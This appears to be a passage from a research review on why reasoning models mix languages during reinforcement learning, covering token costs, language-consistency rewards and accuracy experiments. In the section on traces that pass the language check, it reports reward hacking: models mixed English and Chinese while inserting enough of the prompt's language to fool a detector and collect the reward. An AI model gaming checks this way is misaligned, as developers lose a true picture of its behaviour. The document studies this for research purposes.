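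These averages also group traces by the language of the prompt, not the language of the trace. Most responses to the Chinese MATH500 prompts contained some English, so the Chinese average already includes any reduction in length from using English words. A better test would block English tokens and check whether traces become longer on problems that the model solves both with and without the block.

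In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues tested ten models on MATH500, cutting off responses at 4,096 tokens. Nine used fewer tokens on average when prompted in Chinese; the reduction was 13% for R1-Zero and 2% for R1. If brevity determined the language, we would expect these models to switch to Chinese, but most switching is into English.

### Shorter traces with less reasoning

Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025), in *EfficientXLang*, compared languages more directly by giving DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a large Qwen3 model mathematics problems in English and telling them to reason in one of eight languages. The table shows some results for R1, which nearly always used the requested language. Token counts are averages over four sets of problems, and accuracy is on AIME 2025, counting only traces in the requested language.

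| Reasoning language | Tokens | Saving | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | – | 66% |
| Chinese | 3,009 | 21% | 55% |
| Russian | 3,276 | 14% | 60% |
| Spanish | 2,677 | 30% | 55% |
| Hindi | 3,521 | 8% | 50% |
| Korean | 2,140 | 44% | 46% |

The savings look too large to come from encoding alone. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the non-English traces into English and report that the translations were still shorter than R1's English traces. In one of their examples, Qwen3 simplifies √242. In English, it checks the result twice and tries a different factorization, while in Chinese it factors 242, takes out the 11 and stops. GPT-4o may have condensed some traces in translation, but the example supports the view that the models reason less in other languages.

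This saving comes with lower accuracy on hard problems. On MATH500, R1 was about equally accurate in every language, so a correctness reward would not favor any of them. On AIME 2025, R1 was less accurate in every other language than in English, and it was least accurate in Korean, which had the shortest traces. A correctness reward would favor the longer English traces there unless many of them hit the cap.

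The figures for QwQ-32B are much less reliable. Its apparent saving was 90% in Korean and 88% in Spanish, but only about 6% of its traces for each language were in that language, and the averages seem to depend on how few traces qualified. Training limits can also explain short traces. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes a model trained to reason in Japanese whose trace for one biology question had 1,646 characters, compared with 11,963 for Qwen3. The paper suggests that the cause was a training penalty for outputs above 4,096 tokens.

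For the same content, English usually takes the fewest tokens. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) compared the token counts of English reasoning traces and their translations into Chinese, Korean and German, using the tokenizers of the models that would be trained on them. The translations used more tokens in all three languages, with the smallest increase in Chinese. A Chinese trace that borrows English could therefore save a few tokens. So the usual direction of switching doesn't rule out every version of this explanation, but it does count against the popular one, in which models switch because Chinese is more compact.

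Other recent tests found no general saving from Chinese or from languages other than English:

- Ren and colleagues gave three models 50 software repair tasks in both languages. Chinese took 1.28 times as many prompt tokens as English for MiniMax-2.7, 1.09 times for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 times for GLM-5. All three solved a smaller share of the tasks in Chinese. These counts cover the text the models read, not their reasoning.
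- *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested models in 43 languages and found that Claude used the fewest tokens in English. Its outputs in Thai were about twice as long. For GPT, the length of the output was less closely related to the length of the input, so tokenization explained less of the difference.
- *PluraMath* (2026) found no substantial difference in reasoning length between groups of languages, counted with a Qwen3 tokenizer.

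### Leaving languages that take many tokens

The encoding account explains language mixing better for languages with a high token premium. At a premium of 2, only half as much reasoning fits within the same token limit, and the loss matters most on hard problems, which need long traces. Shafique and Marchisio found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B nearly stopped reasoning in Bengali and largely stopped in Telugu on more advanced problems. We would expect this if the model had learned to avoid scripts that use up its token limit.

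Scarce training data would produce the same pattern. Developers train tokenizers on much the same text as their models, so a language that is rare in that text gets fewer merges and longer encodings. The model also gets less practice reasoning in it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate data scarcity from encoding length while studying how models represent their assistant role in different languages. A language's share of web text still predicted the results after the researchers controlled for fertility. They did not study reasoning or mixing, but their result shows that fertility can be a partial proxy for scarce data.

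Languages with scarce data but relatively short encodings are more informative. Swahili uses the Latin script, and *The African Language Tax* found that Latin-script languages generally take between 1.2 and 4 tokens per word, compared with 6 to 10 for languages in Ethiopic script. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B switched out of Swahili as abruptly as it did out of Bengali, which fits scarce data better than long encodings as the cause. Spanish fits neither explanation well. It is common on the web and takes few tokens to encode, but QwQ-32B complied with requests to reason in Spanish in only 5.6% of traces, compared with 9.7% for Hindi.

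Changing the tokenizer while keeping the pretrained model would separate the two causes more cleanly. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) lists two methods for adapting a pretrained model to a new vocabulary, FOCUS and TokAlign. Researchers could prepare two versions of a model with equal amounts of extra Hindi training but shorter Hindi encodings in one, then train each version with a tight cap and with a loose one. If long encodings make the model switch away from Hindi, the version with shorter encodings should stay in Hindi longer under the tight cap, and the difference should mostly disappear under the loose one.

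## Rewards that ignore readability

Fine-tuning on readable responses and training on human preferences should both discourage a model from changing language halfway through a reply. On this account, models mix languages because the last stage of training rewards only the outcome, so nothing in that stage prevents mixing.

R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it never learned to keep to one language. Other models could learn this and then lose it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 mix languages less than their pretrained versions, as this explanation requires. But both models went through fine-tuning and preference training, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two reduced the mixing.

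Preference training could have done little to keep R1's reasoning trace in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A harmlessness reward covered the whole response but scored only its safety. Both rewards applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement learning stage.

### Restraints that remain

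GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, an earlier copy of the model itself, is β × D. Here β is the penalty's coefficient and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose that at one point in a Chinese trace, the reference model gives English tokens a total probability of 1%, and training raises it to 10%. The divergence at that point is

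0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144

With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.00014. Raising the probability of switching by 0.09 is worthwhile if traces that switch at this point have an average advantage at least 0.0016 (0.00014/0.09) higher than those that don't. When half the traces in a group are correct, this equals a difference of 0.08 percentage points in success rate. With the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the difference would have to be at least 3.2 points.

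DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which divided R1-Zero's training into 26 stretches. If the odds of switching languages rose by 20% in each stretch, they would end up 114 times as high, and a probability of 0.1% would become about 10%. The penalty would apply only to the rise within the current stretch, so it limits how fast the model changes but not how much it changes in total. It also preserves whatever the reference model does, and R1-Zero's first reference was a bilingual base model that no one had tuned for readability.

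A stronger penalty can lower the reward that training reaches. Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on KL divergence from the original model also limits this reward. The divergence can come entirely from changes to the answers, with the traces unchanged, so the proof does not imply that high rewards require foreign words.

There is some evidence that the penalty slows changes of language. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to move gradually from reasoning in English to reasoning in the prompt's language. They found that the penalty held back this change, so they reset the reference model whenever the divergence exceeded 0.2. Mistral removed the penalty entirely for its Magistral models. *Magistral* explains that the model moves far from its reference anyway, and that keeping a copy of the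 reference uses extra computation.

Clipping also limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. Mistral set the upper limit between 0.26 and 0.28, so an update stops raising the probability once it reaches about 1.28 times its value when the model wrote the trace. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the limit was 10, which allows an elevenfold increase. A foreign token with a probability of 0.1% could therefore rise to about 0.13% under Mistral's limit and 1.1% under R1's. Mistral had raised its limit above the usual value so that rare but useful reasoning steps could become more common, and the higher limit would do the same for rare foreign words.

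The format reward does not restrict which language the model reasons in, because it checks only the tags around the reasoning. When Ki and colleagues added a format reward to AdaMame, their training recipe for multilingual reasoning, the language confusion pass rate fell from 70.1% to 67.1% and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 66.2%.

### Training with and without a language reward

DeepSeek tested this explanation directly when training R1 by adding a language consistency reward to the reward for solving the problem. The added reward is the share of the trace's words that are in the intended language.

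DeepSeek then trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that already mixed languages, with and without this language reward. Language consistency fell gradually during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was about the same in both runs, but coding performance was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward for R1 because people prefer readable traces.

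This experiment shows that the language reward can prevent mixing from increasing, but it did not test R1-Zero. The model it used was far smaller and had learned from R1's example data. DeepSeek also observed that mixing was especially common when the training prompts were in several languages, and the lack of a language reward does not explain this.

In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect with M-Thinker, which they trained on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The model received a reward of −1 if an automatic detector found any language other than the prompt's in the trace or the answer. Otherwise, a wrong answer earned 0 and a correct answer earned between 1 and 2, with more for a trace that agreed with the model's own English reasoning.

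With the full reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter version passed the language test on 99.2% of problems in the training languages. When the researchers removed only the language term, the figure fell to 0%, and accuracy rose from 35.6% to 50.2%. The model must still have answered some problems in languages other than English, although the researchers report that it answered everything in English. Its average consistency was 35.6% across five languages other than the training languages, and English, one of the five, can contribute at most 20 points to that average.

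The rest was probably Chinese. In a run that rewarded only correct answers, language consistency was 0% for Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese but 55.2% for Chinese. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 85.9% for Chinese, about the same as before reinforcement learning, even though the training problems included no Chinese. None of these languages had a language reward in that run, so something else must explain why consistency remained higher for Chinese.

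*LANG* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's traces also moved strongly toward English when the researchers removed the consistency reward. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* used a consistency reward to limit the collapse into English, but accuracy fell sharply.

Developers outside China have encountered the problem too. In Mistral's early runs, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral then translated 10% of its English problems into six languages and added a reward of 0.1 when a classifier assigned the problem, the trace and the answer to the same language. It also instructed the model to use the user's language throughout. Mistral reports that mixing became minimal and that the model could reason in languages outside those six. Because Mistral describes these measures together, we can't tell how much the reward contributed.

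### What a successful cure shows

A language reward should reduce mixing whatever the cause. It penalizes English words in a Chinese trace whether the model uses them out of habit, because they are shorter, or because it reasons better in English. DeepSeek's ablation shows that mixing can grow when nothing penalizes it, but that would also be true under most of the other explanations.

The size of the reward needed to stop mixing is more informative. Suppose a correct answer earns c and staying in the prompt's language earns b. If a model succeeds at rate p_E in English and p_L in the prompt's language, English earns more on average when

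p_E − p_L > b/c

Magistral's reward for a correct answer is 0.9 on top of a format reward, so English has to raise the success rate by more than 0.1/0.9, or 11 percentage points. The table gives the corresponding figures for the three systems, assuming DeepSeek's reward for a correct answer is 1.

| System | Gain needed to use foreign words for 4% of the trace | Gain needed to switch the whole trace |
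|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 points | 100 points |
| Magistral | None, if the classifier's label stays the same | 11 points |
| M-Thinker | None, if the detector still reports one language | No gain is enough |

Zhang, Liang and colleagues incidentally tested the 11-point threshold when they trained models with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for consistency. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had 0% consistency in all five training languages, while the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 76.0%.

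The accuracy gaps roughly match these results. The smaller model was 14.4 points more accurate when trained only for correctness than after its first round of M-Thinker training. The gap was 8.8 points for the larger model. Among the larger model's training languages, Korean had the widest gap, at 12.9 points, and was the only one with 0% consistency.

But the larger model kept using Japanese despite a gap of 12.2 points, and the smaller one stopped using French and Portuguese with gaps below 11. Each model was trained on all five languages together, so a shift to English in some of them may have affected the others. The gaps were also measured in finished models and may have been different early in training. Still, the comparison suggests that the small reward failed where English improved accuracy more, which a missing restraint alone would not predict.

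### Traces that pass the language check

If a language reward depends only on a trace's main language, the model can add English and Chinese words without lowering its reward, as long as the detector's label doesn't change.

Ki and colleagues give examples of traces with a perfect consistency score despite obvious mixing. In one, a Japanese solution includes "Let's denote" and "Therefore" in English, and 我们可以得出结论 ("we can conclude") in Chinese. They also measured how many traces contained more than one language. The table shows their results on grade-school mathematics problems for M-Thinker's training languages except Portuguese. It also shows the consistency that Zhang, Liang and colleagues measured on harder problems in all five languages.

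| Model | Consistency on harder problems | Traces with more than one language on easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before M-Thinker training | 6.0% | 52.0% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 99.5% | 92.1% |

The two teams used different detectors and problems, so the numbers can be compared directly only within each column. M-Thinker was almost entirely consistent by its developers' measure. By the other team's measure, it mixed languages in more traces than the model it started from, and in even more after the second round.

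Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same problem when they used M-Thinker's method to train Qwen3 models. The models' traces often contained Chinese and English words. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent fell from 38.2% when at least 80% of a trace's steps had to be in the prompt's language to 22.9% when at least 95% did.

They describe this as reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that the developers did not intend. M-Thinker's method also rewards agreement with an English trace. They suggest that the model reasoned in English and Chinese to earn that reward and added enough of the prompt's language to pass the detector. With a simpler reward, for correctness and overall language only, the figure fell much less over the same range, from 31.6% to 27.2%. A coarse detector therefore allows mixing, but how much occurs seems to depend on what else the training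 rewards.

A language reward that tolerates some mixing can also change the form that mixing takes. Without a language reward, M-Thinker's traces in the training languages moved entirely to English, which involves few switches. If a mostly Japanese trace can earn the reward, the easiest way to keep some English is to insert it into Japanese sentences. The reward may therefore cause some of the heavy switching within traces that it was meant to prevent.

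AdaMame used a stronger incentive that, by the end of training, tripled the reward for a correct answer in the prompt's language. But this reward also depended on the main language of the whole trace. In the training languages, 16.8% of AdaMame's traces still contained more than one language, compared with 19.1% when the reward depended only on correctness.

### Why mixing grows

A reward that ignores readability doesn't penalize language mixing, so mixing can persist. The missing penalty doesn't by itself explain why mixing becomes more common, because GRPO doesn't reinforce mixed traces more than others, on average, if they succeed equally often.

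Models that begin with very little mixing are a partial exception. If a model's language is already almost 100% consistent, it can hardly become more consistent, so undirected changes to the model's parameters will mostly reduce consistency. This could account for some of the decline in DeepSeek's ablation, where mathematics scores stayed about the same. It is a weaker explanation when a model almost completely stops using the prompt's language.

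Two teams fine-tuned models on traces in several languages and then used reinforcement learning with no language reward, but they got different results. The table shows each team's results averaged over French, Japanese, Korean and Thai, plus Portuguese for Wang, Liu and colleagues.

| Team and model | Fine-tuning traces | Measure | Before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 500,000 English, 50,000 in the five languages | Steps in the prompt's language | 82.9% → 1.0% |
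| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | The same | Steps in the prompt's language | 88.9% → 7.3% |
| Ki and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30,000 in the five languages | Language confusion pass rate | 77.6% → 80.1% |
| Ki and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | The same | Language confusion pass rate | 87.9% → 88.3% |

English replaced the prompt's language almost entirely in the first two runs, while language consistency rose slightly in the other two, even though it wasn't rewarded. The first team's fine-tuning data included ten times as much reasoning in English as in the other languages, so reasoning in English may have been much more likely to produce a correct answer. Ki and colleagues used no English traces in fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning also lasted only about 100 batches of problems, and a longer run might have produced more drift.

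Removing the restraint also had little effect in *ExpLang* (2026). The paper first rewarded a model for thinking in the selected language, then dropped this reward in a second stage of training. Compliance stayed about as high as in models that still received the reward. A habit established in one stage of training can apparently last without further reward, at least for a while.

The lack of a reward for readability also can't determine which language takes over. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) illustrates this with an artificial example. The researchers fine-tuned a model so that its way of answering depended on whether it reasoned in English or Chinese. At first it reasoned in Chinese on about 40% of prompts. They then rewarded correct answers on one of two sets of prompts, with no reward for language. Chinese became more common on both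 sets, probably because the way of answering tied to Chinese earned more reward on the set used for training. The same training could presumably have favored English with the pairing reversed.

In Mistral's early runs, the reward did not favor Chinese or Russian over French or Spanish, yet the company reported Chinese and Russian alongside English. The reason those languages appeared must be what the model had already learned or which traces succeeded.

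Training a model to reason in the prompt's language need not make it less accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues gradually raised the required share of reasoning in that language from 10% to 95%. Their 4-billion-parameter model ended with 97.5% of its steps in the prompt's language and an average accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 32.9% for the model trained only for correctness. With a fixed reward of 0.1 for overall language, 93.3% of steps were in the prompt's language and accuracy was 26.8%. The gradual method also began with different fine-tuning data, so the schedule may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a fall in accuracy under a language reward does not necessarily mean the model needs English to solve the problems.

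### Answers under more supervision than traces

If mixing persists because rewards ignore readability, it should be less common in the parts of a response that are scored for readability during training, such as R1's summaries. Consistent with this account, final answers generally follow the prompt's language more often than traces do. It also fits that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, often failed to answer in the requested language.

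However, answers are also much shorter than traces, so there are fewer opportunities to switch languages. R1 may still answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, despite the reward for helpful summaries. Rewarding good answers is not enough to prevent this if the training prompts don't cover the user's language or the reward doesn't penalize replies in English.

A reward can also fail to restrict the language of the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Tibetan translation and headline writing, rewarding outputs whose meaning was close to a reference text. They measured closeness with a multilingual model, which could give a high score to an output that mixed Tibetan and Chinese. To prevent this, they added a second reward that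 was 1 if the output's script was consistent and 0 if it was mixed.

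## Switches that help reach the right answer

Li and colleagues argue that models learn to mix languages because mixing helps them solve problems. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The switches a model makes raise its chance of a correct answer, at least on average.
2. Reinforcement learning makes traces with correct answers more probable.
3. Switching therefore spreads during training.

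The second premise follows from how GRPO calculates advantages, and it seems to hold for habits other than language. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes Qwen2.5-Math models that at first solved some problems with Python code and others in plain language. During training they moved almost entirely to plain language, which had been more accurate on AIME and MATH500 from the start. The change also spread to Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems on which code had been more accurate, and the models got worse there.

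The first premise is harder to establish, partly because a switch can help in two ways. English may be a better language for the rest of the reasoning, in which case a trace entirely in English would do best and the model would have no reason to switch back. Or the switch itself may help at that point, for example by supplying a precise term or interrupting a failed line of reasoning. A trace in two languages could then do better than a trace in either one. Only the second kind of benefit explains why a model would keep alternating.

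### Mixing during one training run

The main evidence that language mixing spreads because it helps models reach the right answer comes from a small model, Tina-Open-RS1. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (*Tina*, 2025) trained it from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, updating only a small set of added parameters. Li and colleagues gave English problems from MATH500 to successive checkpoints of the model and compared the scores of mixed-language and single-language traces.

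| Training step | Traces with mixing | Score, mixed | Score, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.63% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.81% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.44% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.94% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100.00% | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100.00% | 0.688 | – |

Li and colleagues say that GRPO reinforced mixed traces because they consistently did better. That is true up to step 800, but single-language traces scored higher at step 1,200 and had still disappeared by step 1,800.

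The sample was probably very small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which would fit 64 traces per checkpoint, and the scores fit that number too if half points were possible. If so, only nine traces at step 1,200 used a single language, and they earned 5.5 points in total. One fewer correct answer would have lowered their average score to 0.5 and restored the earlier order, so the reversal is weak evidence against the explanation.

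The earlier differences are uncertain for the same reason. At step 0 the mixed traces led by 16 points, with a standard error of about 14. Pooling the first four checkpoints gives a lead of about 20 points, with a standard error of about 7. That lead would be hard to dismiss as chance if the traces were independent, but they may not be, because the same problems presumably came up at every checkpoint.

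It is also unclear whether the two columns compare traces written for the same problem, as GRPO does. Li and colleagues report how far each kind of trace was from the group average, and their figures match a single average over all 64 traces. They also say they used greedy decoding, which produces only one trace per problem. If they did so here, the table compares different problems, and mixed traces could score higher just because the model mixed more on problems that were easier for it.

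Whatever the cause of the gap, it explains only part of the model's improvement. The average score rose from 0.32 at step 0 to 0.62 at step 800. If the share of mixed traces had grown but both kinds of trace had kept their initial scores, the average would have reached only 0.40, which is about a quarter of the rise. The rest came from higher scores within each kind.

The starting score is puzzling because Wang, Asilis and colleagues measured 82.6% accuracy for the same starting model on all of MATH500. Li and colleagues may have chosen hard problems or cut off long responses. If they cut off long responses, mixed-language traces might have scored better because more of them finished.

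The model may not be typical either. It mixed languages in a quarter of its traces on English problems before this training. In the same paper, two larger models that DeepSeek also trained on R1's traces, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, never mixed languages on English problems.

Tina-Open-RS1 was trained with the same problems and rewards as the model in Dang and Ngo's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, where language mixing appeared as accuracy fell. Dang and Ngo trained all the parameters of the same starting model, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps. After step 200 it dropped below 60%, and the outputs became partly unreadable and partly non-English. Mixed-language text also appeared when they added easier problems, again as accuracy declined. In a third run they told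 the model to reply only in English, but mixing persisted after 200 steps.

We would not expect this if the model were learning a useful strategy, but it does not rule one out. Mixed traces could still have done better than unmixed ones while both got worse, and Dang and Ngo did not compare the two. They blame the token cap and the model's multilingual background.

### Blocking the switches

Li and colleagues tested the first premise more directly by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from switching languages. They blocked English words, but not mathematical notation, whenever the model was reasoning about a Chinese problem. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0% (p = 0.0017 in a paired t-test).

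This result comes from the same problems with and without the block, so differences in problem difficulty don't distort it as they can a simple correlation. Hard problems lead to longer traces, more switching and more errors, which can hide a benefit of switching or make switching look harmful.

The drop of 5.6 points is a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. If the test was two-sided, we can estimate from the p-value that blocking English changed about 80 answers, roughly 54 from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right.

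On 118 fill-in problems from the Gaokao, however, the model did better when it could use only Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining text, in which problems of this kind would mostly appear in Chinese. The model still switched to English, as it had learned to do on other problems, where switching helped. This resembles the loss of code on Minerva, where a style that worked well in general replaced one that worked better on those problems.

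Both results fit the idea that English itself is useful. Without any block, the model scored 92.6% on the English versions of the MATH500 problems, so allowing English words in Chinese traces recovered 5.6 points of the 7.6-point gap between Chinese-only and English reasoning. On the Gaokao problems, the model was more accurate when prompted in Chinese, and allowing English words lowered its accuracy.

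But only 4.28% of the tokens in the Chinese MATH500 traces were not in Chinese. It would be surprising if so little English gave most of the benefit of reasoning entirely in English. Perhaps a few words matter a great deal, or blocking tokens may itself hurt performance.

If a model gives an English word a 90% probability in the middle of a sentence, blocking that word forces it to continue with an unlikely one. The rest of the trace may then get worse even if English had no special value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce accuracy in this way. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's (2025) related finding that removing unreadable passages from reasoning traces considerably lowered accuracy. That result is ambiguous in the same way, because the model had not learned to reason from traces with pieces missing.

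Wang and colleagues restricted three distilled R1 models to Chinese characters on Chinese logic puzzles, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 65%. Restricting the models to Latin script on English and French puzzles also changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so blocking tokens is not always harmful. However, this is a partial test, because the models mixed languages only slightly on the Chinese and English puzzles, which left little to block. They mixed more on the French puzzles, but the restriction to Latin script still allowed English.

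A better control would interfere with QwQ-32B-Preview equally often without changing its language. Researchers could block Chinese words as probable as the English ones and let the model use another Chinese word instead. If accuracy again fell by 5.6 points, English would not be the cause of the loss.

### Choosing individual switches

Li and colleagues also tried to identify which switches help. At a single point in a trace, they either blocked a switch the model was about to make or forced one where it would have stayed in the same language, then let the model finish. They labeled a switch helpful if the model got the right answer only with the switch, and harmful if it got the right answer only without it.

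| Problems | Helpful | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (test portion) | 241 | 1,699 | 204 |
| Gaokao | 382 | 2,020 | 268 |

Most switches made no difference to the answer. Not all of the others show an effect of language, because changing one word can alter the rest of a trace by chance. Chance alone would make helpful and harmful switches about equally common, so the excess of helpful switches over harmful ones is a better measure of the effect of language. That excess was 1.7% of switches on MATH500 and 4.3% on the Gaokao problems.

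The second figure is hard to reconcile with the blocking test, in which the model did better on Gaokao problems without English. One reason may be that the labeled switches include forced ones. The researchers placed these where the model could plausibly have continued in either language, so they are not a fair sample of the switches it makes on its own. A few problems with many switches could also distort the totals.

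The researchers then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict these labels from QwQ-32B-Preview's internal activations. While the model wrote, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced ones it predicted would be helpful. In one Chinese trace, it replaced the Chinese name of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the English one. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao problems, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 across five random divisions of the data.

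These gains are small in absolute terms. Each test set contained about a fifth of the problems, roughly 100 from MATH500 and 24 from the Gaokao, so the average gain was between one and two problems on MATH500 and less than one on the Gaokao. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a probe trained on Gaokao problems raised the score by 3.33 points, or one problem, and a probe trained on MATH500 did not raise it.

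The study's score for the probe's decisions also gives reason for caution. The score goes up a point when the probe blocks a harmful switch or forces a helpful one, and down a point for the opposite mistakes. On the Gaokao problems it averaged 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040, so good and bad decisions almost canceled out. A probe trained on MATH500 had a slightly negative average on the Gaokao problems, yet accuracy rose by 2.12 points. If the decisions were no better than chance, the gain was probably chance too. That probe's average was higher on the MATH500 problems, at 0.0056 with a standard deviation of 0.0029.

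Even a reliable probe would show only that well-chosen switches can help. Reinforcement learning reinforces the switches a model makes without guidance, so the explanation holds only if those switches help.

### Restricting the script

To test the choice of language more broadly, Wang and colleagues gave the three distilled R1 models knights-and-knaves puzzles and restricted which scripts they could use in the reasoning trace, but not in the final answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models.

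| Prompt language | No restriction | Prompt's script only | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts, the models did much better when they had to reason in Latin script, which in practice probably meant English. This is strong evidence that reasoning in a particular language can help, but not that switching between languages does. Allowing both Latin and Han scripts was no better than allowing Latin alone, and for Japanese prompts it was 8 points worse.

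When the models were free to mix scripts, their accuracy on the puzzles was also 14 to 24 percentage points lower than when they could use only Latin script. For Arabic and Japanese, they did about as well with free mixing as with only the prompt's script, so mixing seems not to have helped. For Hindi, however, accuracy fell from 35% to 5% when the models could write only in Devanagari.

One result looks like a benefit from combining languages. On Arabic puzzles, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 37% in Arabic script and 45% in Han script, but 81% when it could use both. The other two models showed no similar benefit, scoring 31% and 38% with both scripts.

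The same model's other scores raise doubts about how precisely we can interpret these numbers. It scored 66% when Arabic, Latin and Han were all allowed, compared with 35% when no script was blocked. Those three scripts cover the main languages that Wang and colleagues found in its unrestricted traces for Arabic puzzles, so the restriction should have changed little. The average difference for Arabic and Hindi was 13 points. Something besides the choice of language seems to have affected accuracy, perhaps the removal of rare tokens that derailed a trace.

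Lin and Jurgens also found more evidence that reasoning in a useful language helps than that switching often does. They analyzed 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, across seven languages including Amharic and Yoruba. After they adjusted statistically for the difficulty of each question, traces mainly in English had 1.54 times the odds of a correct answer compared with traces mainly in the prompt's language. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 61%.

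Among traces that mix languages, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. Correct answers were associated with a more even balance of languages and with words that had the right meaning. Switches that read more naturally were slightly more common in wrong answers. These are correlations, but they suggest that a few accurate switches are better than constant alternation. Lin and Jurgens found that models often switch languages to translate part of the question into one with more training data, which could be how such switches help.

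Researchers tested this idea by fine-tuning the models on ordinary translation into English, with no reasoning examples. The models then switched languages less densely and more accurately. In the four languages with the least data, accuracy on reasoning questions rose by 1.70 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11). Learning to translate may also have helped the models understand the questions, so better switching may not account for the whole gain.

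Choosing one language per question can help too. In *x1*, researchers had Qwen3-4B reason through grade-school mathematics problems in English and in other languages. On about 3% to 9% of all the problems, depending on the language, the non-English reasoning succeeded and the English reasoning failed. Not all of these successes are due to the language, because a second attempt in English would also solve some problems that the first one missed. Training the model to choose a language for each question raised its accuracy by 1.10 points, and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.45 points.

 

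### When mixed traces do worse

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 English knights-and-knaves puzzles. Chinese words gradually became more common in its responses over the first 1,800 training steps, even though responses containing words from other languages were generally less accurate and earned lower rewards for their answers.

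If mixing lowered accuracy, reinforcement learning should have discouraged it. But the comparison seems to combine puzzles of different difficulty, and an invented example shows how misleading that can be:

| Traces | Easy puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | All puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42% |
| English only | 68 of 80 (85%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 72% |

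Mixed traces do better on both kinds of puzzle but score 30 points worse overall, because most of them come from hard puzzles. GRPO, which compares traces for the same puzzle, would reinforce mixing in this example. Xie and colleagues used a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, so the example may not apply exactly to their run.

Even within one puzzle, difficulty can lead to both switching and failure if a model tends to switch languages after it gets stuck. The switch would then accompany a wrong answer without causing it. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in QwQ-32B-Preview, which sometimes changed language completely after running into trouble and often still failed.

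Xie and colleagues also found that responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher than responses with "reevaluate", a spelling the model almost never used. The hyphen can't have improved the reasoning, so such comparisons reveal little about causes. The researchers leave open the possibility that mixing languages helps, and suggest that some Chinese tokens might produce internal states that are "favorable" under their training.

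Li and colleagues discount *Logic-RL* because it used a smaller model and a single set of puzzles. The criticism is fair, but their own evidence that language mixing spreads comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

### From a benefit to its spread in training

The two lines of evidence come from different models and opposite kinds of switch. In the blocking test, QwQ-32B-Preview benefited from bringing English into Chinese reasoning. At the training checkpoints, a much smaller Tina model brought other languages into English reasoning. Li and colleagues did not block switches at the Tina checkpoints, and they had no checkpoints from QwQ-32B-Preview's training. A benefit in a finished model may also have arisen late in training, after the model had already begun mixing languages for some other reason.

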